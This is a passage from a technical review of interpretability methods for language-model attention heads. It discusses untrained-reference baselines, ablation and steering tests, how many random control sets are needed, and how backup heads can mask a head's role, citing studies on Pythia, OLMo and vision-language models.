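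The participation ratio measures how much a head's output varies with the input. Xu puts a head's outputs for many inputs into a matrix, calculates its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, and divides each squared value by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The ratio is then

PR = exp(−p₁ log p₁ − p₂ log p₂ − …).

It is 1 if all the outputs lie along a single direction and 8 if they spread equally over eight directions.

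The table shows selected results. A negative value for accuracy, or a positive value for loss, means that ablating the labelled heads did more harm than ablating random heads.

| Checkpoint | Class of head | Training tokens | Selectivity | PR | Accuracy (SDs) | Loss (SDs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, step 1 | First-token | 2 million | 1.3 | 2.1 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| Pythia, step 256 | First-token | 0.5 billion | 1.0 | 10.5 | +0.9 | −1.8 |
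| Pythia, step 512 | Previous-token | 1 billion | 74 | 32 | +1.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia, step 1,000 | First-token | 2 billion | 3.1 | 12.2 | −1.9 | +2.6 |
| Pythia, step 3,000 | First-token | 6 billion | 8.7 | 39.7 | −8.0 | +3.5 |
| OLMo, step 1,000 | First-token | 2 billion | 0.6 | 11.4 | −6.1 | +0.4 |
| OLMoE, step 5,000 | First-token | 20 billion | 4.6 | 54.5 | −8.4 | +2.4 |
| OLMoE, step 200,000 | First-token | 838 billion | 187 | 31.7 | −5.8 | −0.1 |

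In all three models, previous-token heads and heads that attend to their own position reach the selectivity threshold first, and first-token heads reach it last. Ablations show that the heads become important in a different order. In Pythia and OLMo, the heads that later become first-token heads already matter after about 2 billion tokens, long before they attend mainly to the first token. In OLMoE, they matter at every available checkpoint, and the effect of removing them hardly changes between 419 and 838 billion tokens, even though their selectivity rises from 30 to 187.

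At step 512, Pythia's previous-token heads have a selectivity of 74, well above the threshold, yet removing them does not lower accuracy and reduces the loss. An untrained network would have a selectivity near 1, so subtracting its reference rate would leave these labels in place. Xu has no explanation for why the heads do not help the model. The induction heads that would use the copied information may not have formed yet.

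The result also makes step 512 a doubtful reference for previous-token heads. Trott's measurements in smaller Pythia models suggested that these heads form around step 1,000, but in Pythia 1B they already pass Xu's threshold at step 512. Using that checkpoint as the reference would remove labels from heads that have learned the attention pattern.

The finding about first-token heads is harder to interpret. Xu chose the heads by what they do at the end of training and measured how well the model predicted the next token in general. At 2 billion tokens, the same heads may have had a different function. The ablation shows that the model's predictions depended on these heads then, but not that they depended on the heads attending to the first token.

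The controls are also weak. With five random sets, the lowest possible Monte Carlo p-value is 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17, and a standard deviation calculated from five values is imprecise. The standard protocol gives the random sets the same number of heads as the labelled set, but doesn't match their layers. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports that first-token heads never appear in the first two layers, so the random sets can contain early heads that the labelled set lacks. The null result at step 1 provides little reassurance, because an untrained model almost never predicts the right token, so its accuracy can barely fall.

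### A group that beats its null but does not help the model

In the same paper, Xu looked for groups of heads whose attention becomes concentrated on the same inputs, and ablated the most promising ones. Removing each of four groups in Pythia and OLMo did more harm than removing random sets. Xu found another group, of 22 heads in OLMoE, by sorting the inputs according to which parts of the network processed them. Within one category of inputs, the grouping of heads matched their attention labels better than in any of ten random divisions of the inputs, by three standard deviations. But removing the 22 heads improved the model's predictions on those inputs, lowering the loss by 0.65, compared with 0.08 for random sets.

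The choice of measurement can also change the conclusion. When Xu removed nine heads from Pythia 1B, the model's raw score for the correct token fell by 3.00, or 52.5 standard deviations more than with random sets. The loss rose by only 0.05. Xu treats the raw score as the main measure and suggests that later layers partly made up for the missing heads. There is a simpler reason for much of the difference. For a token with raw score z, the loss is

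loss = log(sum of e^score over all tokens) − z.

If z falls by 3.00 and the loss rises by 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. The scores of competing tokens therefore fell too, and lowering every token's score by the same amount does not change the probabilities. The heads did matter, because accuracy fell from 27.9 to 21.1 per cent, but the change in raw score greatly exaggerates their effect. The log-probability that Huang used avoids this problem. It also shows changes that accuracy misses when a model gets nearly every answer right or nearly every answer wrong.

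### How many random sets does a control need?

A single matched random set can be very misleading. Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, studied models that answer questions about recordings of six people speaking in turn. Das made selected attention heads focus on one speaker and measured how often the model then described that speaker. With the best 100 heads, it did so in 90.7 to 99.0 per cent of trials, depending on the model.

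Das then tested smaller groups against five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. The table compares the results for two of the models.

| Model | Heads in group | Success with the group | Success with five random sets | Possible difference from one random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox | 29 | 38.3% | 0.8% to 65.0% | −26.7 to +37.5 points |
| Qwen2-Audio | 34 | 27.5% | 13.3% to 15.8% | +11.7 to +14.2 points |

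In Ultravox, a researcher who drew only one random set could have concluded that the group was much better or much worse than chance, depending on the set. In Qwen2-Audio, any of the five sets would have led to the same conclusion. Testing more recordings would not solve the problem, because most of the uncertainty comes from which heads are in the random set. Das therefore recommends reporting the results for several sets.

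Das's steering test forces heads to attend to a chosen place and shows what they can make the model do, whereas ablation tests whether the model needs them. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) ran both kinds of test on the same heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They ranked heads by attention to the relevant part of an image in 12 ways, varying the question format, the images, and the tokens whose attention they measured. Each ranking gave a set of 100 heads, which they compared with 20 random sets from the same layers.

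For the ablation, they stopped the heads from attending to the image and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. They subtracted the fall for an unrelated image to remove general damage. Some of the results for photographs were:

- heads that attend to the right place from the words of a request such as *Find the truck* scored 0.126, while 250 random sets averaged −0.001;
- heads that attend to the right place from the last token of a question about a numbered panel scored −0.002;
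- the 100 heads with the most attention to images overall also scored −0.002.

The heads chosen by their last-token attention attended to images as much as the heads chosen by the words of the question, but ablating the last-token heads did not impair the model. Kadir and Sonntag also compared each of the 12 sets with random sets of heads from the same layers with similar amounts of attention to images. All the ablation effects remained, so attention to images alone does not explain them.

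None of the 12 sets was significantly better at steering than random heads from the same layers. The set that scored 0.126 on ablation scored 0.148 on steering, and its random sets averaged 0.147. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84. Four of the 12 sets beat all 20 random sets with similar attention to images, but the averages of those controls also varied widely, from −0.29 to +0.43. These tests used the same very strong steering as earlier work, and a small trial suggested that weaker steering might separate some sets from random ones.

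The number of random sets also limited the ablation results. With 20 sets, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.048, so no result can stay significant after correction for 12 tests. Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 sets for the two strongest cases, which lowered the p-value to 0.004, or 0.048 after correction. Only these two cases remained significant. A set of components can also beat every random set and still have a small effect. In a separate test with a maximum score of 0.716, one set of last-token heads scored only 0.001 but beat all 100 of its random sets.

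### Giving a head its early weights back

An untrained reference can also replace part of a single head inside a trained model. Rivière and Trott (2025) did this in *Start Making Sense(s)* with heads that seemed to help Pythia models interpret ambiguous nouns, such as *lamb* in *marinated lamb* and *friendly lamb*. They measured how well the difference between a model's vectors for a noun in two sentences predicted people's ratings of how related its two meanings were. In Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 attended more to the word before the noun as the model improved on this measure.

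They changed only the query and key matrices, which decide where a head attends, in two ways:

- zero-ablation set both matrices to zero, so the head could no longer choose tokens by their content;
- step-1 copying gave both matrices the values they had after the first training update, when they were still almost random.

The rest of the head kept its trained weights and could still pass information on, so step-1 copying tests whether the model depends on the learned attention pattern. As a control, the researchers did the same to two other heads in the same layer.

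In Pythia-14M, performance depended on the learned patterns. Across training, zero-ablating the target heads left 21 percentage points less of the original performance than zero-ablating the control heads, and with step-1 copying the gap was 33 points. In Pythia-410M, Rivière and Trott tested six heads, each against a control head from the same layer. The difference averaged less than one point across the layers and was zero in the best-performing layer. They suggest that the functions of the model's 384 heads may overlap.

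The study also shows why an ablation effect does not confirm a label's wording. In the test sentences, the informative word always came directly before the noun. With a phrase inserted between them, as in *friendly sort of lamb*, one of the two heads in Pythia-14M attended mainly to *of*, while the other still attended to *friendly*. The model needed the first head to interpret the original sentences, but calling it a disambiguation head would overstate what it does. Removing the second head did more harm early in training and removing the first did more harm later, so an ablation at the final checkpoint alone could miss a head's earlier role.

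### When other heads can take over

The number of heads that carry a task can vary between models that perform it equally well. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the ten training runs of Pythia-160m. One task was to complete a sentence about two people with the name that had appeared only once. If Mary and John go shopping and John hands someone a drink, the answer is *Mary*. The researchers ran the model on two versions of each sentence, each repeating a different name, and copied the outputs of some heads at the last token from the first version into the second. They counted those heads as sufficient to carry the answer if the model switched to the first version's answer for more than 90 per cent of prompts.

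All ten runs were between 91 and 99 per cent accurate. One head was sufficient in two runs, four runs needed two heads, and three needed three heads. In the remaining run, the smallest sufficient set found had five heads. The best single head switched the answer for 99.4 per cent of prompts in one run and 23.6 per cent in another. During training, the best head's success rate in one run fell from 93 to 29 per cent while the model's accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 per cent.

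This experiment tests whether heads are enough to carry an answer, not whether the model needs them. A head that carries the answer alone may have backups that start to contribute when it is removed. Ablating it would then do little harm, even though it performs the behaviour in the intact model.

For example, suppose a model is 98 per cent accurate, and its accuracy is 97 per cent without head A, 98 per cent without head B and 40 per cent without both. Tested one at a time, the heads seem almost irrelevant. But once A is removed, removing B lowers accuracy by 57 points instead of none. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this kind of increase to find backup heads. It ablates a set of known heads and then ranks the others by how much their own ablation effects have increased. On the same name-completion task, the method recovered the backup heads that earlier research had documented in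 GPT-2 Small.

The drop can also be small when no other head has taken over. As *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) explains, earlier work found a head in GPT-2 Small that suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. If removing a different head weakens the prediction, this head has less to suppress, and the reduced suppression offsets part of the damage. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both effects in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, one at a time, backup heads contributed more and suppression fell towards zero.

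Zero-ablation can also make a head look more important than it is. A head's output is almost never exactly zero in normal use, so later layers receive an input unlike any in training, and part of the damage may come from that. Huang and Xu both acknowledge this limitation. Mean-ablation and resampling keep the replacement closer to the head's usual output, so a similar effect with either method would make it less likely that the unusual input caused the damage.

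### Which results support which claim?

Huang ranks evidence about a component in five steps: a correlation with the behaviour, information that a probe can decode, an effect of changing the component, an effect specific to the behaviour, and an account of how the component works. A label that beats the untrained reference provides evidence only for the first two steps, however large the difference. The next table shows what such a label supports when combined with an ablation.

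| Label score | Ablation compared with many matched random sets | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Above the reference | More harm, mainly to the behaviour | The component has the learned property, and the model needs it for the behaviour |
| Above the reference | More harm, but to other tasks as well | The model needs the component, perhaps for something other than the behaviour |
| Above the reference | No more harm | Training produced the property, but the model may not use it or may have backups |
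| Not above the reference | More harm, mainly to the behaviour | The model needs the component, either for a property it had before training or for one that the probe misses |
| Not above the reference | No more harm | Neither test gives evidence that the component performs the behaviour, though backups could hide a role |

Even the combination in the first row does not show how the component contributes. New inputs, such as *friendly sort of lamb*, can test this if they distinguish the proposed behaviour from simpler ones.

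Ablating many heads together does not confirm each head's label. In the constructed example, 30 heads score above 0.40. If only ten of them performed the behaviour, removing all 30 could impair the behaviour as much as removing those ten. Ablating the heads one at a time can instead miss every head that has a backup. Neither method gives a count of performing heads that a researcher could compare directly with the corrected count of 41.5.

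Matching can also become impossible when labels are common. With 12 heads in a layer, a researcher who ablates eight labelled heads has only four others to use as controls. In the example, 60 of the 144 heads have a label at the original threshold of 0.20, so some layers could easily have more labelled heads than unlabelled ones. Testing only the 30 highest-scoring heads makes matching easier, but the pool of other heads then includes some with moderate scores that probably perform the behaviour. Ablating those heads in the control would also harm the behaviour, which would make the 30 look less important than they are.
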